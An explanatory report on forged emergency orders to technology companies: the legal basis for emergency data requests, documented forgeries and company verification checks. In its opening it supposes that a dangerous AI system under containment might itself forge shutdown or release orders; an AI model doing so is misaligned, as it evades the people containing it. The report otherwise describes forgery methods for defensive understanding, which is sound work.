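# Forged emergency orders: how fake shutdown, takedown and release instructions could mislead a crisis response

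## What is an emergency order, and why do companies act on one so quickly?

An emergency order is an urgent official instruction to a company to disclose data, remove content, freeze an account or cut off a service. The best-documented kind is the emergency data request, in which police ask a telephone or internet company for a user's data without a court order, claiming that someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Criminals have obtained private data by forging such requests. The same weakness might let an impostor forge a shutdown order, which is an emergency order to disconnect a network, account, domain or computing service. An impostor might also undo a safety measure by forging a release instruction, which is a message that lifts a restriction, for example by restoring a service or declaring the danger over. Either forgery could do damage while officials and companies were trying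 to contain a dangerous AI system, and the AI system might itself be the forger.

When police investigate a kidnapping, the location of the victim's phone could lead them to her. In an ordinary investigation, they would have to show a judge probable cause before a carrier released that location. In a kidnapping, an officer can write directly to the carrier without going to a judge first. According to the *United States Transparency Report* (2026) from Verizon, a large American carrier, the officer must certify in writing that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury, and that it requires disclosure without delay. Verizon's staff then decide whether to release the data. Police use the same process for bomb threats, hostage situations and searches for missing children or elderly people. Apple keeps a team on duty around the clock to answer such requests from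 police anywhere in the world.

### What the law permits

US law generally forbids communications companies to give the government their customers' messages and records, but its exceptions include two for emergencies, both in Section 2702 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*. Paragraph (c)(4) covers records about a customer, such as a name or a list of calls. Paragraph (b)(8), which appears in the U.S. Code (2010) in nearly the same words, covers the contents of communications. Under both, a company may give the material to a governmental entity if it believes "in good faith" that someone is at risk of death or serious injury and that the emergency requires handing the material over at once.

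Under the exception for records, a company "may divulge" them (the text is on FindLaw, a legal reference site), so it is free to refuse. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* also describe emergency disclosure as voluntary.

The legal test also depends on what the company believes, even if the claim turns out to be false. Congress has loosened that test over time. Until 2006, the paragraph on records required a company to believe "reasonably" that there was an "immediate" danger. Congress then changed the requirement to a good-faith belief and dropped the word "immediate". It had already replaced similar wording for contents in 2002. Roughly, a reasonable belief has to stand up to an outsider's judgement, while a good-faith belief has to be honest. Some companies have stricter rules of their own, such as Apple, which still requires the danger to be imminent.

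Another provision, section 2703(e), bars lawsuits against a company for giving information in accordance with a "statutory authorization", a phrase Congress added in 2002. A company deceived by an impostor could argue that this protects it if it honestly believed the request, though the provision does not mention forgery. There is little public oversight. The Attorney General must report to Congress each year on the accounts whose data the Department of Justice received through the emergency exceptions, but the report does not have to count data given to state or local police or to impostors.

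The compulsory routes work differently, as Mir and Mackey (2025) explain in *How Cops Can Get Your Private Online Data*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. A subpoena is a demand that a prosecutor, a police agency or a grand jury can issue without a judge's approval. It need only be relevant to an investigation, and under federal law it mainly covers basic facts about a customer: name, address, call records and means of payment. A warrant can cover the contents of messages, but a judge must first find probable cause that evidence of a crime will turn up. A court order for records such as login histories falls between the two, and police must offer specific facts to get one.

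A company has to obey a valid subpoena or warrant, and it can cite that duty afterwards. In *Testimony of Chris Miller* (2026), the general counsel of Verizon's consumer business told a Senate subcommittee that the law had compelled Verizon to hand over information in response to subpoenas from 2023. A company that answers an emergency data request cannot use this defence, because it chose to answer.

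The company also has more to decide when it receives an emergency data request. When a warrant arrives, a judge has already weighed the facts, and the company mainly has to check that the document is real and what it covers. A judge may not have reviewed a subpoena, but the company usually has time to question it and can challenge it in court. With an emergency data request, whoever is on duty has to weigh the facts, with little to go on beyond the officer's word.

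Mir and Mackey object to this arrangement altogether. They argue that volunteering information outside the legal framework erodes everyone's right to privacy, and that the legal process should determine what a company shares even in urgent circumstances. Their rule would end the voluntary disclosures that forgers of emergency data requests rely on, but it would also make the detectives in the kidnapping wait for a judge, a delay that Congress decided not to impose.

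### How many requests arrive

Large carriers routinely handle emergency data requests. Verizon received 35,001 from US law enforcement in the first half of 2026, or about 190 a day, plus 5,850 from emergency call centres about particular 911 calls. The number from law enforcement has changed little since 2021. In the second half of 2023 it was 36,033, or 28 percent of the 127,876 demands of all kinds. That share has since dropped to 20 percent, mainly because subpoenas and warrants have increased.

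Online platforms receive fewer emergency requests. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put emergencies at 6 percent of the company's US requests in the first half of 2025, which comes to about 4,900. Meta postponed its figures for the second half of the year, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Company and area | Period | Emergency requests | All government demands for user data | Emergency requests that produced data |
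|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, US | January–June 2026 | 35,001 | 173,827 (excluding national security demands) | no separate rate |
| Meta, US | January–June 2025 | about 4,900 | 81,064 | no separate rate |
| Apple, worldwide | July–December 2025 | 3,343 | counted by type | 79% |
| Apple, US only | July–December 2025 | 1,143 | counted by type | 75% |

The share of emergency requests that companies grant is harder to establish. Krebs on Security (2024), a news site on computer crime, reported that Verizon provided records in response to about 90 percent of requests in the second half of 2023. That rate covers subpoenas, orders and warrants as well as emergency requests, so it does not show how often emergency requests alone succeed.

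Verizon probably released data in response to nearly all emergency requests, though this is a rough inference from the 2026 figures. It released nothing in about 6 percent of all cases, or some 10,400 demands. It also released nothing for about 7 percent of subpoenas and 14 percent of warrants and general orders, which together make some 11,400. The second number exceeds the first because the percentages are rounded, but the two are close enough that very few of the demands that produced no data could have been emergency requests.

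Apple provided data less often. It rejected or challenged 258 of the 3,343 requests it received and gave no data for them. It also gave none for another 433, for other reasons such as having no relevant data. Its count of rejections does not separate forgeries from genuine requests that were unclear or failed to show an emergency.

Some companies have almost no practice with emergency requests. Anthropic, an AI developer, recorded none in the second half of 2025, compared with 22 ordinary requests for customers' content or other data.

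### Four kinds of instruction

Besides disclosing data, an official may urgently want a company to remove content or freeze an account, shut down a service, or release something from a restriction. Forging each kind of order does a different kind of harm, and the company can repair some of these harms much more easily than others.

A company that complies with a forged disclosure request gives a person's home address, location or private messages to someone who may want to stalk or blackmail them. The company can warn the victim once it discovers the fraud, but it cannot get the information back.

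Removing content or freezing an account is easier to reverse because the company can restore the page or unlock the account, although the owner may have lost income or an audience in the meantime. Deletion may be permanent, so Apple requires a court order showing unlawful use, not just a claim of urgency, before it restricts or deletes an account. It makes an exception where it has verified that a child is in danger. Apple received 246 requests to restrict or delete accounts in the second half of 2025, restricted accounts in 215 cases and deleted them in 17.

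A preservation request is milder because the customer can keep using the account. Under section 2703(f), a company must keep a copy of existing records for 90 days when a governmental entity asks, even without a judge's approval. Forged requests involving money are more serious. Matt Donahue, who founded Kodex, a firm that screens police requests for technology companies, told Krebs on Security that prospective clients feared forged requests to freeze funds and in some cases to seize them. Seizure is the greater risk because a bank can quickly unfreeze an account but may never recover money that has left it.

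A shutdown order affects more people than the other instructions, because everyone who depends on the service loses it, including people with no connection to the emergency. Engineers can usually restore the network, but that doesn't help someone whose call for an ambulance failed during the outage. Verizon says it has not received government orders to shut down or restrict access to its services or networks, so its staff would have no genuine order on file to compare with the first one that arrived. The company says it would assess the legality and proportionality of any such order.

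The harm from a forged release instruction depends on what the restriction was preventing. If a bank unfreezes a thief's account, or a hosting company reconnects a server that an intruder controls, the money or the intruder may be gone by the time the company reimposes the restriction an hour later. A false all-clear could also cause harm, even without an instruction to release anything. Google may delay notifying a user about a request during an emergency, and notifies the user if it learns that the emergency has passed. A false report that a kidnapping was over could in principle lead Google to alert the kidnapper while the victim was still captive.

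### Authenticity, authority and grounds

The recipient of an urgent instruction has to determine whether it really comes from the person or body it names (its authenticity), whether that person or body has the legal power to give it (its authority), and whether the facts claimed to justify it are true (its grounds). An instruction can pass any one of these tests and still fail another.

It is hard to tell whether an emergency order is authentic because so many people could have sent it. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that the United States has roughly 18,000 police jurisdictions. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told the site that there is no validated master list of the people entitled to make these demands. Companies with customers abroad face even more possible senders. The 3,343 emergency requests Apple received came from more than 40 countries and regions. Even a real police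 address doesn't prove that a request is genuine, because criminals have broken into police accounts and sent forged requests from them.

Whether a sender has authority depends on what the message tells the company to do. The threshold is low for an emergency disclosure, because the statute refers simply to a governmental entity and the company decides for itself whether to disclose. A detective can properly ask for a kidnap victim's location, but she generally has no power to make Apple delete the suspect's account on her own authority. An official could also send a shutdown order in good faith without having the legal power to give one.

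The grounds for a request are the hardest part for the company to judge. The officer certifies that an emergency exists, but a reviewer in an office hundreds of miles away can seldom confirm it independently. The officer may be lying or may have believed a hoax. Criminals already phone police with invented hostage situations and bomb threats to send armed officers to a victim's home. A similar hoax could lead an honest officer to make an authentic, properly authorised request about an emergency that does not exist, and checking the officer's identity would not expose it.

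### Two ways to be wrong

A company that receives an urgent instruction can make the mistake of obeying a forgery or of delaying a genuine order. In both 2022 and 2024, Krebs on Security described this as a choice between possibly leaking a customer's record to the wrong person and possibly having someone's blood on its hands. More checking makes the first mistake less likely but, unless the check is very quick, makes the second more likely.

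Companies that receive emergency data requests are mostly under pressure to act quickly. If a kidnapped child dies while a reviewer waits for a call back, the police will know, and the newspapers probably will too. A wrongful disclosure can stay hidden for months. Apple normally tells customers about requests for their data, but it reserves the right not to when notice could put someone at risk of injury or death. A forger's story will usually describe that kind of risk, and the person whose address leaked may never learn how it got out. The legal protection also covers giving information, while a company that hesitates has to rely on its freedom to refuse and on the public's understanding.

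That pressure is greater for some instructions than for others. A ten-minute delay in locating a kidnapped child may lead to the child's death, whereas the same delay in unfreezing a bank account will usually just annoy its owner. A release instruction can also be urgent if the restriction has cut off a hospital's telephones. A company could cause serious harm by delaying a genuine shutdown order, which may be meant to stop damage that grows by the minute, or by obeying a forged one, which would start doing damage immediately.

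## How have criminals forged emergency requests for data?

In 2025, the office that handles police requests at Charter Communications, a large American internet and cable company, received an email that appeared to be an emergency request from an officer in Florida. Within minutes, Charter sent back the name, home address, phone numbers and email address of a customer, a video-game player in New York. The sender belonged to a group that digs up people's private details for paying clients. Jacobs reported the case in *Hackers are pretending to be cops*, a TechSpot article about an investigation by the magazine WIRED.

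The forgers had prepared for the checks a reviewer was likely to make. They wrote from a web address closely resembling the Jacksonville sheriff's office's, faked the department's phone number, and used real officers' names and badge numbers.

Charter declined to comment, and much of the story depends on one member of the group, who gave WIRED documents, recordings and screenshots. He claimed that similar tricks had worked on Apple, Amazon and the video platform Rumble. His files seemed to show Apple answering a forged request with the home address and phone number from an iCloud account. Apple did not reply to WIRED. Amazon said it had noticed irregularities, blocked an impersonator and since added safeguards, which it would not describe. It is unclear from Amazon's response whether the impersonator got any data before being blocked.

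The group's totals are weaker evidence. The same man said it had made as many as 500 forged requests and earned more than $18,000 in August alone. He also said he had received $1,200 for one job, and 15 jobs at that price would bring in $18,000. The earnings therefore do little to support the figure of 500, and someone who sells forgeries has a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

Phoning to check a request did not necessarily expose the group. In one of its recordings, an Amazon employee called to confirm an emailed request. In another, an employee of a technology firm tried to verify a fake subpoena. Since the hackers had the recordings, both employees were presumably talking to them and not to the police.

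### The forgeries of 2021 and 2022

Hackers began sending forged requests to technology companies in January 2021 or earlier. In mid-2021, Apple and Meta responded to some of them by providing customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), according to *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*, a Bloomberg report carried by the South China Morning Post. The same hackers sent a forged request to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, but Bloomberg could not establish whether Snap provided any data.

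Bloomberg relied on three unnamed people who knew about the matter, and neither Apple nor Meta confirmed that it had released data. Apple pointed to its guidelines, under which it may contact an officer's supervisor to confirm a request. Meta said it had worked with police on this case, as it does when it suspects fraud, which comes close to admitting it had received a forgery.

Security researchers suspected that some of the hackers were minors in Britain and the United States. Investigators linked some of the requests to the Recursion Team, whose members later joined Lapsus$, a gang that broke into Microsoft and Nvidia. Krebs on Security reported that the Recursion Team's founder began selling forged requests to order in April 2021, at age 14, for $100 to $250 each.

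Discord, a chat platform, was more open about its own mistake. In early 2022 it received and complied with an emergency data request for the internet addresses that an 18-year-old from Indiana had used. Discord said it had checked that the request came from a genuine police account. The account was genuine, but the check could not show who was using it, and the company learned only later that a criminal had taken it over.

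Bloomberg's sources thought the hackers probably wanted the data mainly for fraud, since a victim's personal details can help a thief get past the security on an account. In April 2022, Bloomberg reported that criminals had also used such data to harass women and minors and to pressure some of them into making sexual images. Slashdot's *Tech Giants Duped Into Giving Up Data Used to Sexually Extort Minors* quotes the report, which named Google, Snap and Twitter as other companies that had complied with forged requests. Bloomberg's sources for this story were also unnamed, but four were federal law enforcement officials. Google told Bloomberg only that it had uncovered a fraudulent request in 2021, according to Android Authority.

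Prosecutors in a New York criminal case described failed attempts to obtain data as well as a successful one. Nicholas Ceraolo and Sagar Steven Singh belonged to ViLE, a group that collected people's personal details and demanded money to keep them offline. Between February and May 2022, Ceraolo used the hijacked email account of a Bangladeshi police official, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Charged for Breaching Federal Law Enforcement Database* (2023). He told one social media platform that a subscriber had taken part in "child extortion" and had threatened Bangladeshi officials. The platform sent him the subscriber's address, email address and telephone number.

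Ceraolo then tried the same account on an online gaming platform, whose employees spotted the fraud and discussed it publicly. In revenge, he had an associate pose as a local American police officer and send a forged subpoena to one of the platform's suppliers, asking for details about the people who ran the platform. The supplier did not provide any information.

The two men also sought data more directly, using an officer's stolen password to enter a federal agency's website for sharing intelligence with local police. QNS (2025), a local news site in Queens, reported that both confessed to this. Within a day, Singh was threatening a victim's family to get control of the victim's Instagram accounts.

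In 2025 a federal judge sentenced Singh to 27 months in prison and Ceraolo to 25 for identity theft and conspiracy to break into computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft*. Prosecutors had also accused Ceraolo of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years, but the judge did not sentence him for it. The details of how he fooled the social media platform therefore come mainly from the prosecutors' complaint, and no jury has tested them.

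### A stalker's fake warrant

A forger does not have to be a skilled hacker. In autumn 2023, Robert Glauner of Albuquerque was trying to reach a woman near Raleigh, North Carolina, who had cut off contact after they met online. He posed as a detective from the nearby town of Cary, claimed that she was a homicide suspect and sent Verizon fake search warrants for her phone records with a state judge's name on them. Verizon accepted the warrants, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Albuquerque Man Sentenced for Threatening and Stalking a Raleigh Woman* (2025). The company gave him her full name, address and new phone number, as Bromell (2024) recounted in the criminal law digest *News Roundup*. He also got her phone logs.

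Glauner's disguise was poor: he wrote from a private email account, and the department had no officer by the name he used, as 404 Media reported in *Verizon Gave Her Data to a Stalker*. The address should have raised doubts, and a call to the Cary police would have settled them. A Verizon representative later texted the woman that the impostor had "also victimized us".

Glauner used the records to contact the woman's family, friends and workplace. He then drove across the country to Raleigh, sending her threats on the way. He had a knife and rope with him when police arrested him there on 6 November 2023. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 and received 65 months in prison. By August 2024, Verizon was facing a lawsuit over the disclosure.

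In *Verizon Gave Phone Data to Armed Stalker Who Posed as Cop*, 404 Media linked Glauner's case to the wider trade in forged emergency data requests, but Glauner presented his documents as compulsory. He therefore didn't have to convince a reviewer that there was an emergency, although a warrant also names a court, which the company can contact as a second check.

### What the FBI told companies in 2024

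In August 2024, the FBI noticed an increase in criminals' online posts about these forgeries. On 4 November, it warned companies in *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) that criminals were probably breaking into American and foreign government email accounts and using them to send forged requests to companies in the United States.

Most of the examples came from the criminals' own advertisements and boasts. In August 2023, one offered to teach people to forge requests for $100. That October, another wrote that a government email account let its user "become" a police officer, and that the data obtained could help in attacks on government offices. In March 2024, a criminal claimed to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. In August 2024, another was selling such accounts, including American ones, along with stolen genuine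 subpoenas. These claims don't show how many forgeries succeeded, but they suggest that buyers no longer needed to break into a police account themselves.

In the only example that involved a named company, the payments company PayPal refused a forged request about a supposed investigation into child trafficking. A criminal posted photos of the request. The forger presented it as a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement by which one country helps another gather evidence, and included a case number and a legal code. The FBI did not explain how the forgery was detected.

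The FBI advised reviewers to think critically about any emergency data request, because criminals use the urgency to rush the analysis. It told them to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the laws cited fit the country the request supposedly comes from. For instance, police abroad would not attach an American subpoena or quote the U.S. Code. A reviewer with doubts should contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent.

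Checking the paperwork will catch a careless forger, but it does much less against someone who has a real police account and stolen subpoenas to copy. Contacting the authority is then the most useful part of the advice, provided the reviewer does not do so by replying to the hijacked account. The FBI also urged companies to get to know their local field office so they would already have someone to call.

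The rest of the notice mostly covers ordinary computer security, such as passwords of at least 16 characters and a second login step that resists phishing. A company that follows all of this advice can still receive a forged request through a town police department that has not followed it.

### Imitation, hijacked accounts and insiders

A forger can imitate an agency, take over one of its accounts or recruit someone who works there. Each approach gets past different checks.

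Forgers fooled Charter and Verizon by imitating real requests. A forger makes a message look as if it came from an agency that never sent it. He relies on the agency's authority, since a genuine officer could have made the same request, and he invents the emergency. The best way to catch him is to ask the agency whether it sent the request, using contact details that did not come from the message.

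Impersonators can fool police too. Members of a German harassment group phoned police stations, pretended to be officers on duty and obtained people's details from a police database, according to heise online's *Targeting user data*.

A forged request sent from a hijacked police account comes from a genuine address, so checking it against a list of real police addresses falsely reassures the reviewer. The company has to contact the named officer some other way to find out that the officer didn't write it. The former prosecutor Mark Rasch told Krebs on Security that the whole system is only as secure as the least secure police officer's email account. In 2022, a security executive told Bloomberg that stolen police accounts could sell for as little as $10.

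American accounts were apparently harder to steal than foreign ones. A hacker told Krebs on Security in 2022 that getting an American government account had become nearly impossible, but by 2024 the FBI had found a criminal offering such accounts for sale. Criminals have also hijacked accounts on request portals. The man behind the Charter forgery claimed that his group had done this on Kodex before the company locked the group out.

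Reviewers should be able to reject requests from some stolen accounts without discovering the theft, because the sender's office would lack the authority to make them. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that one criminal's stock in March 2022 included accounts at education departments in Brazil and Saudi Arabia. An education department has no obvious reason to investigate a kidnapping, so a reviewer who asked what the sender's office does would have grounds to refuse, but checking only for a government address would not reveal the problem.

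An insider would be the hardest to catch. If a corrupt officer sends a request under his own name, it is authentic, and he can vouch for it when the company calls. He also appears to have authority because emergency data requests are part of his job, though he has no right to make one for a criminal who is paying him. A reviewer would then mainly have the invented emergency left to question. A supervisor might expose the officer, but only if the company contacted them directly.

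There is little evidence that this has happened. The man who spoke to WIRED claimed that his group was negotiating to rent an American deputy's access after someone had posted the deputy's personal details online. In return, the group would take those details down. The deputy would also have got a share of the profits, according to The National CIO Review's *Hackers Masquerading as Cops Exploit Loophole in Big Tech Data Requests*. TechSpot and the Review were both retelling WIRED's story, so they do not corroborate each other, and neither reported that the deputy had agreed.

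### Why nobody knows how often forgeries succeed

After the first reports in March 2022, Senator Ron Wyden asked technology companies and federal agencies how often criminals were abusing emergency data requests. The FBI's notice two and a half years later still gave no figure for how many forgeries companies had received or answered.

The companies' own statistics can't show how many emergency requests were forged, because a company fooled by a forgery counts it among the genuine requests it answered. Meta received 21,700 emergency requests worldwide in the first half of 2021 and provided data for 77 percent of them, or about 16,700. If one in a hundred of those 16,700 had been forged, impostors would have obtained data about 167 times in six months, but the published figures would be the same if they had obtained it only twice.

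Apple provided data in response to 93 percent of the 1,162 emergency requests it received in the second half of 2020, and to 79 percent of those it received five years later. The rate may have fallen because Apple became better at spotting forgeries, or because police sent it more genuine requests that it could not grant.

Most of the successful forgeries that became public did so because of what happened after the company replied. A hacker showed the Discord forgery to a journalist, another hacker talked to WIRED about Charter, and Glauner drew attention to himself by threatening his victim. Someone who obtained an address and used it quietly would be much less likely to appear in the public record.

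People who sell forgeries overstate the number of forged emergency requests in their boasts, and their claims are hard to add up. The FBI noted that many criminals also use the term "emergency data request" for subpoenas and treaty requests. The claim of 500 requests could therefore include documents that never mentioned an emergency.

Prosecutions are no better a measure. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Krebs on Security in 2022 that most criminal hackers probably considered these forgeries too risky. If he is right, a small number of cases could mean there are few forgers, but it could also mean the police rarely find them. Arrest does not always stop forgers. A hacker who knew the Recursion Team's founder told the site that police had arrested the teenager several times and that the forgeries resumed after each release.

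No prosecution for forging requests to technology companies appears to have drawn wide attention in 2026. The closest case, reported in *Arrested man allegedly impersonated NSA elite hacking unit, Supreme Court chief justice* (Starks, 2026), involves county offices in Indiana. Prosecutors allege that in September 2025 Joshua Culver posed as an officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, and threatened a sheriff's office with "adverse action" unless it gave him information, including where his biological daughter was. They also allege that he sent a court clerk a false directive from the head of an NSA hacking unit, ordering the county to drop a case against him and cancel warrants. The directive used a name for the unit that the NSA had dropped in 2017 and did not revive until July 2026, months after the clerk received it.

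## How do technology companies check an urgent request for data?

Each company sets its own checks. An American officer has to email an emergency request to Apple, for example, but submits one to Microsoft by logging in to a website. No company can fully protect its customers by itself, because a forger who wants a woman's home address can try her phone maker, her email provider and the shop that delivers her parcels, and he needs only one of them to accept his request.

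### How five companies receive emergency requests

Apple still relies on email. Under Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines* (2025), an American officer fills in an emergency form and sends it from an official email address. The officer should also give contact details for a supervisor Apple may consult. In July 2026, Apple was still launching a request portal, a website where registered officials submit orders instead of emailing them.

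Microsoft takes every police request through a portal open only to agencies and officers it has vetted, according to its *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. Microsoft sends the data back through the same portal. An emergency request must also be on official letterhead, carry an officer's signature, describe the danger and explain how the data would help. Meta has a portal too, and officers need a government-issued email address to access it, according to its *Information for law enforcement authorities*.

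Google and Amazon run portals for these requests but have also let officers without an account submit them in other ways. As of May 2024, those officers could email Google a signed form from a government address. In late 2025, Amazon had a separate emergency form on which the sender declared that he was an authorised law enforcement officer. An impostor could make the same declaration, so the protection depends on what Amazon's staff check next.

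Companies have a good reason to accept urgent requests outside their portals. A small-town officer may never have dealt with Google before a child goes missing, and the child may not have time to wait while Google approves an account. But a forger will look for the route with the fewest checks, so a strict portal adds little protection if the company checks emailed requests less strictly.

The companies also define an emergency differently. Meta accepts imminent harm to a child as well as a risk of death or serious injury to anyone. Apple's *EMERGENCY Government / Law Enforcement Information Request* also includes imminent, serious threats to the security of a state or of critical infrastructure. The American emergency exceptions cover only death and serious injury, so Apple's wider definition presumably matters mostly for requests from abroad. Those requests would be hard to check, because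 a reviewer in California can ask a local police station about a kidnapping but has few people to ask about a secret threat to a foreign government.

### What an address and a document can show

The weakest check is to look at the sender's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. A police agency's domain shows at most that the sender can use a mailbox there, which a hacker may also be able to do. Someone involved in the forgery trade told KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that hackers who break into police email systems sometimes create new accounts there. An address created this way would pass the check even though no officer had ever used it.

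Apple sends its response to the officer's official mailbox, which adds a little protection beyond checking the address. A forger who has only disguised his address would not receive the data, but one who has taken over the mailbox would, as would one using a lookalike address that Apple's staff had mistaken for the real one.

Reviewers can learn more from the request itself. Microsoft may reject a demand because it is unsigned, the dates are wrong or the agency has exceeded its authority. In the second half of 2025, it rejected 20.6 percent of 27,412 police requests for consumers' data, or about 5,650. These figures cover requests of every kind, and Microsoft also rejects some for being too broad or meant for another company, so the number of rejections can't be used to estimate the number of forgeries.

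A well-made document mainly shows that the sender knows what a request should look like. Emergency data requests usually don't name a court that the company could ask to confirm them.

Google's questions are more useful because they deal with the facts of the emergency. The officer has to explain how the data could prevent the harm. If the request involves a Gmail message, Google asks for a copy with its full header, which records where the message came from and how it travelled. If police got the account name from another company, Google also asks for other identifying details, because many services let people sign up with an email address they have not verified. Someone could have made a threat from an account registered under a stranger's address, and Google's questions might stop an honest officer from obtaining the stranger's data by mistake.

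A forger can still invent a consistent story, but he has to supply more details, and a reviewer can compare some of them with Google's own records.

### Asking the agency

In a call-back, the reviewer contacts the supposed sender using contact details found independently of the message, such as a number on the police department's official website. This is a stronger check because it involves someone whom whoever sent the message may not control. In *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* (2026), Miller-Osborn, an analyst at the security firm Dataminr, recommended a call-back for every emergency data request.

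Apple's check with a supervisor offers limited protection, because the officer who sends the request also supplies the supervisor's details. A forger could name an accomplice or himself. The check becomes a call-back only if Apple finds the supervisor another way, such as by calling the department's main number and asking for them. Meta likewise requires a direct phone number on each request. Meta can use that number to clarify a request, but not to confirm the identity of the person who provided it.

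The reviewer also needs to ask whether the named officer sent this request. The people who fooled Charter used the names and badge numbers of real officers, so a receptionist asked only whether the officer worked there would truthfully have said yes.

Calling to check each request takes time, though perhaps less than companies fear. If each call took ten minutes, Verizon's 190 or so emergency requests a day would need about 32 hours of staff time, or four people working full shifts. Finding the right person to call is harder, because someone has to keep thousands of police numbers up to date, and a small department may have nobody at its desk at 3 a.m. who knows about the case.

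Even a successful call won't expose a corrupt officer, or an honest one who has fallen for a hoax.

### Accounts, devices and past behaviour

With a portal, the company can check an officer's identity before any emergency, while there is time to phone the department. In 2025, for example, Amazon asked officers who were registering for details it could use to authenticate their professional credentials, and sent a code to their phones. It also treated a typed name as a legally binding signature. This makes the officer answerable for the request, but anyone logged in to the account can type the name.

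A request from a registered account shows that the sender has the login details of someone the company once approved. That person may since have left the police, or the login details may have been stolen. The company can at least close a suspicious account, which it cannot do with a police department's mailbox.

Meta's experience suggests that requiring officers to register is not enough to stop impostors. Facebook already had a portal that required registration when, according to Bloomberg, Meta gave data to impostors in mid-2021. It is unclear from Bloomberg's account whether the impostors used the portal.

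A company can also check whether the officer has used that phone or computer before. This would help catch a thief who has only bought a password, because his device would be unfamiliar. The check is less effective against malicious software on the officer's own computer. Matt Donahue, co-founder of Kodex, told Krebs on Security that such software is one of the main ways criminals steal police passwords. The check doesn't help at all if an impostor opened the account, because the company would recognize the impostor's own device. Honest officers also change phones or borrow a colleague's computer in a hurry, so an unfamiliar device is a better reason to call than to refuse the request.

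An officer's past behaviour is harder to copy than a password or device. A detective who has sent fraud subpoenas to a bank for three years and suddenly asks five social networks for the addresses of teenage girls should attract attention, even if the password and device are right. Miller-Osborn advised companies to look for unusual numbers of requests and logins from unexpected internet addresses.

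This check is the best of the six at exposing a hijacked account, provided the thief behaves differently from its owner. It helps less when an officer has no history, and many officers will make only a few emergency requests in a career. An impostor can also build up a history. Donahue described how a scammer might first ask a company to freeze an account, which seems like a small favour because the company hands nothing over. When the scammer asks for the money days or weeks later, the company is already used to dealing with him.

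### Kodex and its figures

Each company sees only the requests it receives, so a forger can write to fifty companies and be a new contact at each. Kodex, which Donahue helped found in February 2021, tries to solve this by running portals for many companies.

Donahue had worked for the FBI, where he found the handling of data requests antiquated and often dependent on faxes, and he left to fix it. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was Kodex's first big client. By November 2024, Donahue said, 60 technology companies were routing all their police requests through Kodex.

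Each Kodex client has a separate portal and cannot see requests sent to other clients, but it can see whether the same officer or agency has ever contacted another client. It can also see the internet addresses the officer used and the age of the officer's email address. A mailbox that a hacker created last week would stand out, even at a real police domain. Kodex also rates each agency, with higher ratings for those with a long record of valid requests.

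When an officer with a verified address sends an emergency request for the first time, Kodex passes it to the client with a warning and tries to verify the emergency itself. It changes the rating once it learns more. This avoids delaying genuine requests, but the client may have to decide before Kodex has finished checking. Donahue acknowledged that one client could still receive a forgery, but said Kodex could then protect the rest.

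The only detailed figures on how often requests fail such checks come from Kodex. It told Krebs on Security that it had handled 1,597 emergency requests in the twelve months before November 2024. Of these, 485 (30 percent) failed second-level verification, a further check made after Kodex has accepted the sender's account or address.

A request can fail a check without being forged. A genuine officer may have gone off duty before anyone could confirm the request, or may have described a situation as an emergency when it wasn't. Kodex's figures don't separate these cases from requests by impostors, and they can't include forgeries that passed the checks.

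Kodex's rate is also not a safe guide to other companies. At Verizon, it would mean more than 10,000 failures in the first half of 2026, or nearly 60 a day. Kodex's clients include cryptocurrency exchanges and a growing number of financial institutions, which may attract more thieves than a telephone company. Its sample is small, too. In 2022, Donahue said emergencies made up less than 3 percent of the requests on Kodex's portals, compared with 5 to 30 percent elsewhere, depending on the industry.

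Kodex also said it had suspended nearly 4,000 police users in the year before November 2024, including 1,521 in the Asia-Pacific region and 460 in the United States. That is more than twice the number of emergency requests, so most of these users could not have sent one. Kodex must have suspended them for other reasons, such as doubts about their registration or about other kinds of request.

By mid-2026 the network had grown to 15,000 agencies and 150,000 investigators, according to *Fraudulent emergency data requests*, a guide on Kodex's website. The guide gives no newer failure rate. It says a company should confirm that the agency exists, that the person works there and that the request fits the person's usual work. The advice is sensible, but Kodex sells this kind of verification, and parts of the guide overstate the problem. It counts the stalker's fake warrants at Verizon as an emergency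 data request, and it presents Verizon's 90 percent response rate for all demands as the rate for emergencies alone.

Sharing reputations can also shut out legitimate requesters, a risk that Kodex does not dwell on. According to the guide, a requester who fails verification at one company has failed it everywhere. That would stop an impostor from trying one company after another, but it would also block an honest detective who failed by mistake, possibly during a kidnapping.

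Kodex is now automating more of the work. *The Infrastructure Behind Every Government Data Request* (2026) describes a system in which AI reads a request and identifies the data requested, and software helps prepare the response. Kodex also previewed a way for a client's own AI agent to do some of this work. A person at the company must still approve every release. How much that check helps depends on whether the person examines the request or simply approves the prepared response.

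### How impostors have got into portals

In September 2025, a criminal group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters posted a screenshot of what looked like an automatic email from Google confirming a new account on the Law Enforcement Request System, Google's portal for police. Google then acknowledged that someone had created a fraudulent account there. It said that it had disabled the account, that nobody had used it to make a request and that no data had been accessed (Paganini, 2025, *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*).

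The group created its own account instead of hijacking an officer's. TechRadar's *Google confirms hackers created their own account in sensitive law enforcement portal* reports that Google requires advance approval for an account and that an agency email address alone is not enough. Google did not explain how the impostors got past this check. Either Google approved someone it should have rejected, or the group found a way around the approval process.

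Google said that no data leaked, which is credible, but Google is the only source for this. The group stood to gain from publicity. It also claimed to have got into the FBI's background-check system, and the FBI declined to comment.

Criminals have taken over Kodex accounts that belonged to real police. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* describes screenshots from one account, which apparently belonged to a national police force. They show a page for creating a new request to companies including Meta, Discord, Snapchat, Coinbase and the investment firm Fidelity. The screenshots are good evidence that someone got into the account, but they don't show that any company answered a forged request.

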